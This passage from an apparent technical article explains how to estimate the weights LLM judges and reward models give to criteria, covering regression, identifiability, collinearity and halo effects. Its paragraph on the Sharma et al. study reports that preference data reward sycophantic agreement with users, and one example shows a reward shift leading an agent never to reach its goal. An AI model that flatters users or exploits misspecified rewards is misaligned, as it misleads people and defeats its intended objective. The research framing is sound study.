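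Policy capturing was slow because someone had to score every case on every cue. Language models sped up this scoring, and two studies from 2023 applied the method to preference data. Go and colleagues used it to build a reward model. They took 20,000 examples from each of two datasets, had a language model score the criteria, standardised the scores, and fitted a regularised logistic regression to human choices. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the largest coefficients on one dataset were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality.

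They tested the result by selecting the best of 16 responses and asking Claude 2 to compare it with a randomly chosen one. On the same dataset, the selected response won 81% of the time with their GPT-3.5 version and 59% with an ordinary reward model. Part of that gap comes from GPT-3.5 being stronger than the model behind the ordinary reward model. When both versions used the same smaller model, the win rates were 74% and 59%, though on the second dataset they were only 58% and 56%. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) later matched or exceeded the performance of these expert-written criteria with ones found automatically.

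*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) also used regression, in this case to explain sycophancy. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, and the study used the results to predict which response people had preferred. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior (a statement of which coefficients are plausible before seeing the data) that serves the same purpose as the penalty. The prior centred the coefficients on zero with an average size of only 0.01, so any larger coefficient needed strong support from the data.

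The model, a simple weighted sum of features, predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, nearly matching the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points (a coefficient of about 0.24). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also raised the probability of winning.

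A coefficient of this kind averages over all the pairs, so it combines agreement with users who are right and agreement with users who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates the two by examining three preference datasets with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The positive weight that Sharma and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence that people reward flattery than it first appears.

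### Weights for 21 judges

Cao and colleagues ran a much larger version of this procedure in September 2026. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and used 21 judges with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge compared every pair on all 87 attributes in both presentation orders, which took 182.7 million requests in total.

The researchers first tested whether judges that chose different winners also judged the responses' attributes differently. Two small judges picked the response in the second position about 80% of the time on attribute questions, so the main analysis used the other 19. Pairs of these judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners, which the researchers call "hidden consensus."

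That figure covers only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, which was 22% of the possible comparisons when the winners differed. When the researchers used a single order, which included less reliable answers, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on overall winners 76.7%. The hidden consensus therefore applies to differences that both judges can detect reliably.

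The judges also agreed less on some of the attributes with the largest weights. Among all 21 judges, pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%. Many split verdicts could therefore come from disagreement about the facts, even if the judges weight the attributes similarly.

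The researchers then fitted a regularised logistic regression to each judge's own verdicts. Each judge's weights were highly repeatable, with corrected split-half reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986, but the mean correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. For example, given the same attribute comparisons, Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions more heavily than correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

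Estimation error can't easily explain these differences. When the researchers simulated verdicts from 19 judges with identical weights and refitted the weights, the mean correlation was 0.944, far above the observed 0.609. Differences in perception don't seem to explain them either. When the researchers replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with the majority view and refitted the weights, the mean correlation was 0.575 and prediction accuracy hardly changed, from 82.2% to 82.0%.

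They also found that when two judges agreed on every attribute both could resolve, and there were at least 20 such attributes, the judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some of these splits may come from noise, from attributes that only one judge could resolve, or from how much the responses differed on an attribute, which a direction doesn't record. Requiring 40 shared attributes reduced the figure to 7.5%, but it also changed which pairs of responses qualified.

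Verdicts still depend on how a judge perceives the attributes. Replacing a judge's attribute comparisons with another judge's, while keeping its fitted weights, reduced prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B reduced accuracy only to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements weren't equally large, so these figures don't measure how much perception and weighting each contribute to disagreement. They also collected each overall verdict only once, so it's unclear how many of the mispredicted verdicts were due to inconsistent judging.

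The high reliability depends on pooling all the datasets. When the researchers fitted weights to single datasets, the split-half correlations ranged from 0.193 to 0.780. The lowest was for a dataset of 807 pairs, very few for estimating 87 coefficients, but a summarisation dataset of 4,000 pairs reached only 0.395. Weights estimated from a few thousand choices and a long list of criteria may therefore not repeat as well as those from the pooled data.

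### Fitting the weights to a different standard

The same regression can show how to weight a judge's perceptions to match someone else's preferences. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the reference labels, which came from people, AI systems or benchmark answers. They trained on 75% of the pairs and tested on the rest. This is close to Brunswik's other regression, except that it predicts the labels instead of the truth.

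Reweighting raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from RM-Bench, where agreement rose by 29.37 percentage points. The researchers sampled only RM-Bench pairs with a plain right answer and an elaborate, formatted wrong one, so penalising length and formatting could raise agreement. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 points.

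On JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, reweighting lowered average agreement by 2.35 points. Agreement for the strongest judge, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Its original verdicts were evidently based on information that a weighted sum of 87 directions didn't capture.

The researchers also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, and with rubric prompting, which adds criteria to the judge's instructions. They used four judges and measured the percentage of reference labels that each method matched.

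| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 63.79 | 66.74 | 70.79 | 66.91 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.70 | 66.43 | 70.96 | 64.81 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.78 | 70.80 | 72.46 | 70.16 |
| Fine-tuning, all training labels | 72.94 | 73.50 | 75.65 | 68.48 |
| Reweighting, all training labels | 69.49 | 71.58 | 74.29 | 72.04 |
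| Rubric prompting, 6 attributes | 66.83 | 68.14 | 73.33 | 68.07 |
| Reweighting, 6 attributes | 68.58 | 70.94 | 73.26 | 70.69 |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all the training labels. Cao and colleagues suggest that, with enough data, fine-tuning can learn new perceptions and more complicated trade-offs that a single set of weights can't. They ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so small differences may not repeat.

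Reweighting beat rubric prompting on three judges and was 0.07 points behind on the fourth. The rubric listed the six attributes with the largest fitted weights but let the judge decide how much each should count. The comparison therefore shows the value of fitting numerical weights to labels, but doesn't test whether a judge could follow weights written in its instructions.

A judge can agree more often with the labels without adopting the intended priorities. Rubric prompting raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by about three points, yet the judge's fitted weights moved further from the weights fitted to the labels. For all four judges, rubric prompting also made the verdicts harder to predict from the original attribute comparisons. The judges may have assessed the attributes differently, or combined them in a way the linear model doesn't describe.

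### Errors in the criterion scores

Regression treats the criterion scores as correct. If they contain random errors, the fitted weight of that criterion shrinks. In a linear regression with uncorrelated criteria, the true weight is multiplied by the criterion's reliability:

reliability = (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose a grader's true weights are 1.2 per accuracy point and 0.4 per 100 words. The true accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model scoring accuracy makes random errors with the same standard deviation. The reliability of the measured scores is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, which halves the fitted accuracy weight to 0.6. The length weight stays at 0.4 because a computer can count words exactly. One accuracy point therefore seems to be worth 150 words instead of 300. Random errors have a similar effect in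 logistic regression, though the formula is more complicated. These errors tend to make graders appear to put more relative weight on easily measured qualities than they do.

When criteria are correlated, measurement errors can also shift weight from one criterion to another. Suppose a grader scores responses only on accuracy, with a true weight of 1 for accuracy and 0 for thoroughness. Both qualities have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the thoroughness scores are exact, the fitted weights are 0.39 for accuracy and 0.37 for thoroughness. Thoroughness gets weight because it helps predict the part of true accuracy that the noisy scores miss. More data wouldn't fix this, and fitting random halves of the data separately would give similar wrong weights.

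Other errors make weights too large. If a model uses only half of the intended range when scoring accuracy, so that a true difference of 2 points becomes a difference of 1, the fitted weight per point doubles. An error that adds the same amount to every score does not change the weights, because it changes only the constant term in a linear regression and cancels out in comparisons between two responses.

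*Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features* (Bruno and Becker, 2025) shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. Three language models scored eighth-grade stories, written in response to six prompts, on five criteria from 0 to 4. Bruno and Becker then used ridge regression without negative weights to predict the stories' human grades from each model's scores. The table gives the average weights, scaled to add up to 1 apart from rounding.

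| Criterion | GPT-4o Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Narrative technique | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Transitions | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Descriptive language | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Conclusion | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The human graders' priorities were the same in every column, apart from small differences in which stories each model successfully scored. Yet descriptive language received 8% of the weight with one scorer and 47% with another. Gemma's scores also gave the worst predictions, with an average agreement of 0.59 on held-out stories (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.78 for Llama.

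Bruno and Becker trust the GPT and Llama weights more, partly because those weights match their own view of what matters in a story. But they had no human scores for the five criteria, so they couldn't check which model's scores were correct. Preferring weights that look sensible is also risky when the aim is to discover a grader's priorities, since a grader with strange priorities should produce strange weights.

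The right source of criterion scores depends on what the weights are for. An LLM judge's own scores are the right ones for describing its priorities, even when it rewards an answer that it wrongly believes is correct. Finding out how the judge treats answers that really are correct requires accurate scores from elsewhere. The choice changed the results in the study by Cao and colleagues, where harmfulness had an average weight of −5.71 when each judge supplied its own comparisons and −2.54 when all used the majority view, on a scale where each judge's average weight has a size of 1.

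Even the numbering of a scale can cause errors. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on five benchmarks. They reversed the numbers in each rubric without changing the descriptions, so that "excellent" became 1 instead of 5, then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same result both ways. They also ran the original rubric twice, because a judge's scores can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

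In 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, scores matched less often after the reversal than when the judge repeated the task unchanged. On a benchmark of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time with an unchanged rubric and 80.8% of the time with reversed numbers. For gpt-5.4, the rates were 86.2% and 81.9%. Larger models weren't reliably better. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters was more sensitive to the reversal than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

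Kim and colleagues didn't fit weights to these scores, so the effect on fitted weights isn't known. It would depend on whether the reversal shifts all scores equally, which would do no harm, or shifts some more than others. The results do show that scoring everything twice can overestimate reliability. Gemma-4-31B's scores look almost free of error by that test, because an error caused by the numbering appears in both runs.

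Their remedy is to score each response in both directions, convert the reversed score, and average the two. If the errors in the two directions were independent and equally large, averaging would raise the reliability of the accuracy scores in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.67. The fitted weight would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and one accuracy point would appear to be worth 200 words, still short of the true 300.

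## When do the data leave the weights undetermined?

Different sets of weights can fit a grader's scores or choices equally well, even if every criterion score is exact. A weight is identified when only one value is consistent with the data and the assumptions. Identification can fail because choices don't contain the necessary information, or because the responses never vary in a way that separates the criteria. More data of the same kind won't help in either case, but it does help when the responses vary in the right way and there are too few of them for a precise estimate.

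### What choices can't reveal

Suppose a reward model's score for a response to prompt q is the usual weighted sum plus an amount g(q) that depends only on the prompt:

R(A) = g(q) + w₁x₁ᴬ + … + wₖxₖᴬ

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a term g(q) that depends only on the prompt cancels from the difference between their scores. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from every answer about tax without changing the probability of any choice. Choices therefore can't determine a weight for anything that is the same for both responses, such as the difficulty of the question.

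This ambiguity is harmless when a system picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It matters when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every training example that scores below 3, because the choices don't show whether a 3 on one prompt is as good as a 3 on another.

Choices also can't separate the size of the weights from the grader's consistency. If β measures how consistently the grader acts on its priorities, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

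P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ)))

where each d is again Response A's criterion score minus Response B's. Doubling β and halving every weight gives the same probabilities. A judge with twice another's accuracy weight may therefore care more about accuracy, or it may only be more consistent. Trade-off rates are unaffected, because β cancels when one weight is divided by another. Overall scores don't have this problem, since the grader reports them on a scale of its own.

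In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out, for several kinds of data, which changes to a reward function would leave the data exactly the same, and whether those changes would affect the behaviour that training produces. The prompt term doesn't affect that behaviour in ordinary training, because it raises or lowers the reward for every response to a prompt equally.

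*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where an undetectable change does affect behaviour. People compare short segments of an agent's behaviour, each made up of a series of steps. The standard model assumes that they tend to prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. If two segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between their sums. But suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step turns that loss into a gain of 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

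The best-known applications to language models treat a whole response as a single step, so adding a constant to the reward changes every response's total by the same amount. The problem could return when developers reward an agent for each step of a task that it can end early.

### Why noise can help

Perfectly consistent choices can contain less information than noisy ones. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky action is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risky action is worthwhile if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, a person who always prefers the larger reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. These choices reveal the order of the rewards but not their relative sizes, which determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

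If the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the proportions can be recovered from the error rate, but this may take an enormous amount of data. With β equal to 1, the person would mistakenly prefer playing safe to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and once in 60,000 if it were 11. Another solution is to ask about the gamble itself. Knox and colleagues note that Skalse and colleagues did this with preferences between probability distributions over outcomes.

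Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They prove that, under this model, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one, though not necessarily the true function itself. This holds even when the preferences contain no noise. In a simple delivery game, the regret model also predicted people's preferences better than the standard model did.

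The proof assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they lack expertise in the task. The same data can therefore identify a reward under one model of choice but not under another, so anyone who reports weights also needs to defend the choice model.

### Asking for more than a choice

Graders could provide more information if they were allowed to say that neither response is better overall. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study feedback with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in a different way. They ask whether this feedback could reveal several separate rewards instead of a single total.

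Their model gives each option a hidden value on each of d objectives. Let δ be the list of differences between two options. Each possible answer gets a score:

- first option better: half the sum of δ
- second option better: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

Here β is a general tendency to call options incomparable, and γ measures sensitivity to conflict. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. Suppose there are two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If the first option leads by 3 on both, the model's probability that the person prefers it is 84%. If it leads by 3 on one and trails by 3 on the other, the probability of "incomparable" is 94%.

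Drago and colleagues assume that each hidden objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons vary enough. With k features, they need at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences, or 55 for 10 features. They also need some pairs that differ in the same direction by different amounts, to separate conflict from the general tendency to call options incomparable.

Under these assumptions, the answers always determine the sum of the objectives. They determine the differences between objectives only up to an unknown scale, because a larger γ with smaller differences gives the same probabilities. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

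For example, if the first option leads by 3 on one objective and ties on two others, the differences are (3, 0, 0). Another set of objectives could give (2, 2, −1), where the first option leads on two and trails on one. Both lists have a sum of 3 and the same standard deviation, so each answer has the same probability under both. A rotation of the three objectives turns the first list into the second, and it also preserves the sum and standard deviation for every other pair.

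The researchers describe their identifiability guarantees as vacuous above three objectives and conjecture that any model faces a limit of this kind when there are four possible answers. Behaviour that is best for the sum can still be recovered with any number of objectives. Fitting is also difficult because a standard algorithm may stop at a local optimum, and the bound on the resulting error includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data.

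The rotation problem arises when an investigator tries to discover hidden objectives from judgments alone. In this model, the investigator can infer how much each known feature contributes to the total but, with three or more objectives, can't determine which objectives it contributes to. An investigator who has separate scores for accuracy and completeness avoids the problem, because those scores fix what each criterion means.

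### Responses that vary together

Measured criteria can still be inseparable if the responses don't vary in the right way. Suppose accuracy and completeness always receive equal scores in some batch. The toy grader's overall score, leaving out politeness, is then

0.6 × accuracy + 0.3 × completeness = 0.9 × accuracy

If each response scores equally on both criteria, any pair of weights that adds up to 0.9 gives exactly the same overall scores. Weights of (0.9, 0) and (0.3, 0.6) both fit, and so does (1.2, −0.3), even though it penalises completeness. More responses with equal scores on both criteria wouldn't narrow the choice.

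In general, an investigator can't separate the weights if some combination of the criteria is the same for every response. If a rubric scores the length of the introduction, the length of the rest and the total length, the first two always add up to the third. No two of these need to be closely correlated, so checking correlations pair by pair can miss the problem. A safer test is to predict each criterion from all the others and look for nearly perfect predictions.

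When the data are choices between two options, the criteria have to vary within pairs. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) formally require the vectors of differences between paired options to span the whole space of criteria, which means that no nonzero set of weights gives a weighted sum of zero for every pair. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the weights can then be estimated to any desired precision with enough comparisons. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

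Cherukuri and Lala measure error partly by the angle between the true and estimated weights. An angle is appropriate because it ignores the overall size of the weights, which choices don't determine when the noise level is unknown. Spanning is a yes-or-no condition, and data can meet it while varying very little in some directions.

### Bounding a ratio

Many pairs reveal little about trade-offs even when they meet the spanning condition. If one response is both more accurate and more complete, a consistent grader with any positive weights prefers it. Even after five thousand such choices, the ratio of the two weights could be any positive number.

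Pairs where the criteria conflict are more useful. Suppose a consistent grader chooses a response that is 1 point more accurate and 2 points less complete than the alternative. The weighted difference must be positive:

w₁ − 2w₂ > 0, so w₁ > 2w₂

The same grader then rejects a response that is 1 point more accurate and 3 points less complete:

w₁ − 3w₂ < 0, so w₁ < 3w₂

Together, these choices show that both weights are positive and that w₁/w₂ is between 2 and 3. The investigator can then offer the grader a response that is 2 points more accurate and 5 points less complete. The ratio is between 2.5 and 3 if the grader chooses this response, and between 2 and 2.5 if the grader rejects it (or exactly 2.5 if the grader was breaking a tie).

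Testing the midpoint each time halves the range of possible weights, so seven comparisons would narrow it to less than 0.01. Whole-number scores from 0 to 10 may prevent this because they allow only certain ratios. With more criteria, each choice rules out the weights on one side of a boundary, and the remaining weights form a cone.

An inconsistent grader can produce contradictory bounds, such as w₁ > 2w₂ from one choice and w₁ < 1.5w₂ from another. Contradictions can also arise when the data combine graders with different weights. The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistency by using how often the grader makes each choice.

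Under that model, even pairs without a conflict can contain some information about the ratio. Suppose a grader prefers a response 82% of the time when it leads by 2 points on accuracy and 1 on completeness, and 77% of the time when those leads are reversed. These rates correspond to score differences of 1.5 and 1.2:

2w₁ + w₂ = 1.5 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.2

The solution is w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.3, but their ratio depends on a five-percentage-point gap between two success rates and on the logistic formula being correct. Conflicting pairs give more direct evidence, because the grader has to give up one quality to get the other.

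### When criteria are nearly inseparable

Real criteria seldom move together perfectly, so a regression usually returns a single set of weights. If the criteria are closely correlated, those weights can be very imprecise. Statisticians call this collinearity. For a linear regression with two criteria that have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is larger than it would be with uncorrelated criteria by a factor of

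1 / √(1 − r²)

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of responses, so if they grow by some factor, restoring the original precision requires multiplying the number of responses by the square of that factor.

| Correlation between criteria | Standard error multiplied by | Data needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 times |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 times |
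| 0.93 | 2.7 | 7.4 times |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 50 times |

Correlations of about 0.93 are realistic for LLM judges, since researchers have reported them on the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto.

Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness, and each estimate would have a standard error of 0.05 if the criteria were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.93, each standard error rises to 0.136. If the fit gives accuracy too much weight, it also usually gives completeness too little.

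As a result, the estimate of the sum of the weights is still precise, with a standard error of 0.05, but the estimate of their difference has a standard error of 0.27. If the estimates equal the true values, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 1.00 for the sum and from −0.22 to 0.82 for the difference. The investigator knows how much the two criteria count together but can't say which one counts more.

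### Halo

Criterion scores may be correlated because good responses really tend to be both accurate and complete. They may also be correlated because the judge lets a general impression of the response affect every score instead of assessing each criterion separately, which psychologists call the halo effect.

The halo effect can produce weights that are unrelated to the judge's priorities. Suppose a judge's overall score is just its general impression, with a variance of 1. Its accuracy and completeness scores are that same impression plus independent random errors, with variances of 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for completeness. Regressing the overall score on the other two gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 and completeness a weight of 0.25. These weights suggest that the judge values a point of accuracy twice as much as a point of completeness, but it never traded one against the other. Accuracy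 gets more weight only because its score is a less noisy copy of the general impression.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for halo in 12 LLM judges. The judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies in Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The average correlation between a judge's competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Students who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at others, so, as Sunkavalli notes, these correlations alone aren't evidence of halo.

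To separate the two explanations, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicted each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. He then measured how the prediction errors correlated across competencies, to see whether a judge that is unexpectedly generous to an essay on one competency is also generous on the rest. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

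It isn't clear whether LLM judges have more halo than people. In the planned comparison, trained human raters scored English essays from another dataset, and their correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.26. The judges therefore seemed as bad as people or worse. Sunkavalli later had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed them all together. The result reversed:

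| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The humans' scores hadn't changed, but the human figures rose because the statistical model now included the judges. Halo estimates from studies with different essays or models therefore can't be compared directly. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved.

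The study also tested a way to reduce halo. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate request instead of all five at once, the median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. This supports using a separate prompt for each criterion when collecting scores to fit weights. However, the test was exploratory, some halo remained, and the result doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate.

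Pooling scores from several judges can also make the criteria rise and fall together, because a harsh judge gives lower scores on all of them than a lenient judge does. The judges in this study differed by up to 219 points in average severity on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Giving each judge its own constant in the regression removes this source of correlation, provided each judge's severity stays the same across responses.

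### Good predictions from the wrong weights

Fitted weights can predict a grader's verdicts accurately and still be wrong, because very different weights can predict almost equally well. This result is known as the flat maximum, since accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from their best values.

In psychology, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reported in 1974 that linear models with random weights of the right sign predicted outcomes better, on average, than expert judges, and that equal weights did better still. In 1976, Howard Wainer argued that replacing a regression's weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly, as long as each criterion is scored so that higher values predict higher outcomes.

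The reason is that correlated criteria make different weighted sums nearly interchangeable. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances between the criteria, the correlation between totals with weights w and v is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Suppose a grader weights accuracy twice as heavily as completeness, and both scores have a variance of 1. The table compares the grader's totals with totals from equal weights and from weights that favor completeness over accuracy.

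| Correlation between criteria | Correlation with equal-weight totals | Correlation with reversed-weight totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.929 |
| 0 | 0.949 | 0.800 |
| −0.5 | 0.866 | 0.500 |

When the criteria have a correlation of 0.93, a model with the priorities backwards still predicts the grader's scores almost perfectly. If the differences within pairs are normally distributed with the same correlation, the grader's weights and the model's favour different responses in only about 4% of pairs. All these disagreements occur in the 12% of pairs where one response is more accurate and the other is more complete. Random variation in the grader's choices could easily hide a difference that small. Changing the weights affects the fit much more when criteria conflict, as brevity and completeness often do.

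*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) shows how little weights can matter to a ranking. It evaluated 25 language models on 718 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Clinicians wrote or revised 6,901 criteria for the responses and weighted each from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A model's score for a conversation was the share of the total weight it earned.

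The researchers then gave every criterion the same weight. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the original, the leading model stayed first, and no model moved more than two places. They also multiplied each weight by a random factor, typically raising or lowering it by up to about 65%. Across 200 repetitions, the rank correlation never fell below 0.996.

Someone who saw only the ranking could therefore learn almost nothing about the clinicians' priorities. Small movements are also hard to interpret, because only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically significant. By contrast, adjusting for response length moved the leading model from first to seventh. Rein and colleagues caution that this adjustment probably goes too far, since useful advice makes a response longer.

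The weights can matter for individual responses even when the ranking of models is stable. In a sample rubric from the benchmark, acknowledging someone's pain has a weight of 12 and giving the number of a crisis line has a weight of 18. If two otherwise equal replies each meet a different one of these criteria, the clinicians' weights favour the reply with the crisis line, but equal weights produce a tie. Such differences can largely cancel out when the benchmark averages hundreds of conversations. They matter more when a reward model compares two replies, and training can steer a language model toward the responses where two sets of weights disagree.

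Investigators should therefore test fitted weights on conflicting pairs as well as on a random sample. In the example with a correlation of 0.93, the reversed weights agree with the grader's on 96% of all pairs but on only two-thirds of the conflicting ones.

### Ways to narrow the answer

The most direct remedy is to design the comparisons. Market researchers do this in conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose between products whose features vary according to a plan. A study of cars might ask people to choose between a cheaper car with a short range and a more expensive one with a long range, then vary the prices and ranges. An investigator can do the same with a grader by writing pairs of responses in which one is more accurate and the other more complete.

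If the two qualities vary independently across the designed pairs, collinearity no longer inflates the standard errors. Pairs for which the grader is about equally likely to choose either response are especially useful. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the grader chooses a given response. A pair with P = 50% therefore contributes about five times as much information as a pair with the same criterion differences and P = 95%.

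Pan and colleagues used a similar design in their test of conflicting criteria, but they told the judges only which response was better on each criterion, not by how much.

Designed comparisons assume that the writer can change one criterion without affecting the others. Adding a missing point to an answer may also make it longer or harder to read, and the grade might reflect those changes. Some combinations may be impossible, such as an answer that is both exhaustive and 12 words long. Designed comparisons also assume that the grader grades artificial responses the same way as ordinary ones.

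When new comparisons aren't possible, an investigator can add assumptions about the weights. The toy grader's actual weights are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. If the two criteria always have equal scores, the data determine only the sum of their weights, 0.9. Ridge regression then chooses roughly 0.45 for each, because its penalty favors the weights with the smallest sum of squares. This produces a single answer, but the data fit any other split with the same sum equally well.

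The repeatability check described in the previous section can fail to detect this. Fitting random halves of the data would give about 0.45 for both weights each time, so the estimates would look highly reliable. A better check is to vary the penalty or prior and see which weights change.

A prior based on the rubric's stated weights is particularly risky when the aim is to test whether a grader follows that rubric. Where the data are uninformative, the fitted weights will stay close to the stated ones, and the grader will seem to comply.

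Investigators can also require the weights of desirable qualities to be zero or positive. This constraint rules out solutions such as (1.2, −0.3), but it still allows everything from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9) when the scores are equal. It also assumes that the grader never penalises a desirable quality, which may be the fault the investigator is trying to find.

Investigators can also group criteria that the data can't separate. In the example with a correlation of 0.93, they could average accuracy and completeness into a single criterion called substance and give it a weight of 0.9. That weight is precise because it is the sum of the two separate weights. But it predicts a gain of 0.45 when either quality rises by a point alone, while the true gains are 0.6 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. Grouping works well if the two qualities will keep moving together and nobody needs to know the trade-off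 rate between them.

Finally, the investigator can report every set of weights that fits the data acceptably. For the consistent grader whose ratio is between 2 and 3, this would be the whole interval. For every ratio in that interval, one extra point of accuracy outweighs the loss of one point of completeness but not the loss of four. Whether two points of accuracy outweigh the loss of five points of completeness depends on whether the ratio is above 2.5, so the investigator should leave that question open or ask the grader.

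The set of admissible weights still depends on the linear rule, the choice model and the list of criteria. If the list omits a quality that the grader rewards, the interval may be narrow and wrong.

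## What if the weights are not constant?

A weighted sum gives each criterion the same weight for every response, prompt and rater. A regression returns one weight per criterion even when the grader doesn't work this way. That weight is an average over the data, so it can change with the data even if the grader stays the same.

### Vetoes and thresholds

Suppose a grader gives every unsafe response 0 and every safe response its quality score, from 0 to 10. Making a response safe then adds 9 points if its quality is 9 and 2 if its quality is 2, so safety has no single weight.

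A linear regression on this grader's scores will still give each criterion a constant weight. If safety (scored 0 or 1) and quality are unrelated in the data, the fitted weight of safety is the average quality, and the fitted weight of quality is the share of responses that are safe. The table shows two batches scored by the same grader.

| | Ordinary requests | Risky requests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are safe | 90% | 50% |
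| Average quality | 6 | 4 |
| Fitted weight of safety | 6 | 4 |
| Fitted weight of quality | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Quality points that seem to make up for being unsafe | 6.7 | 8 |

Both figures in the last row are wrong, because no amount of quality makes up for being unsafe. For the ordinary requests, the fitted rule is −5.4 + 6 × safety + 0.9 × quality. It gives 3.6 to an unsafe response with a quality of 10, which the grader scores 0, and 3.3 to a safe response with a quality of 3, which the grader scores 3. The rule still explains 95% of the variance in scores if quality has a standard deviation of 2.

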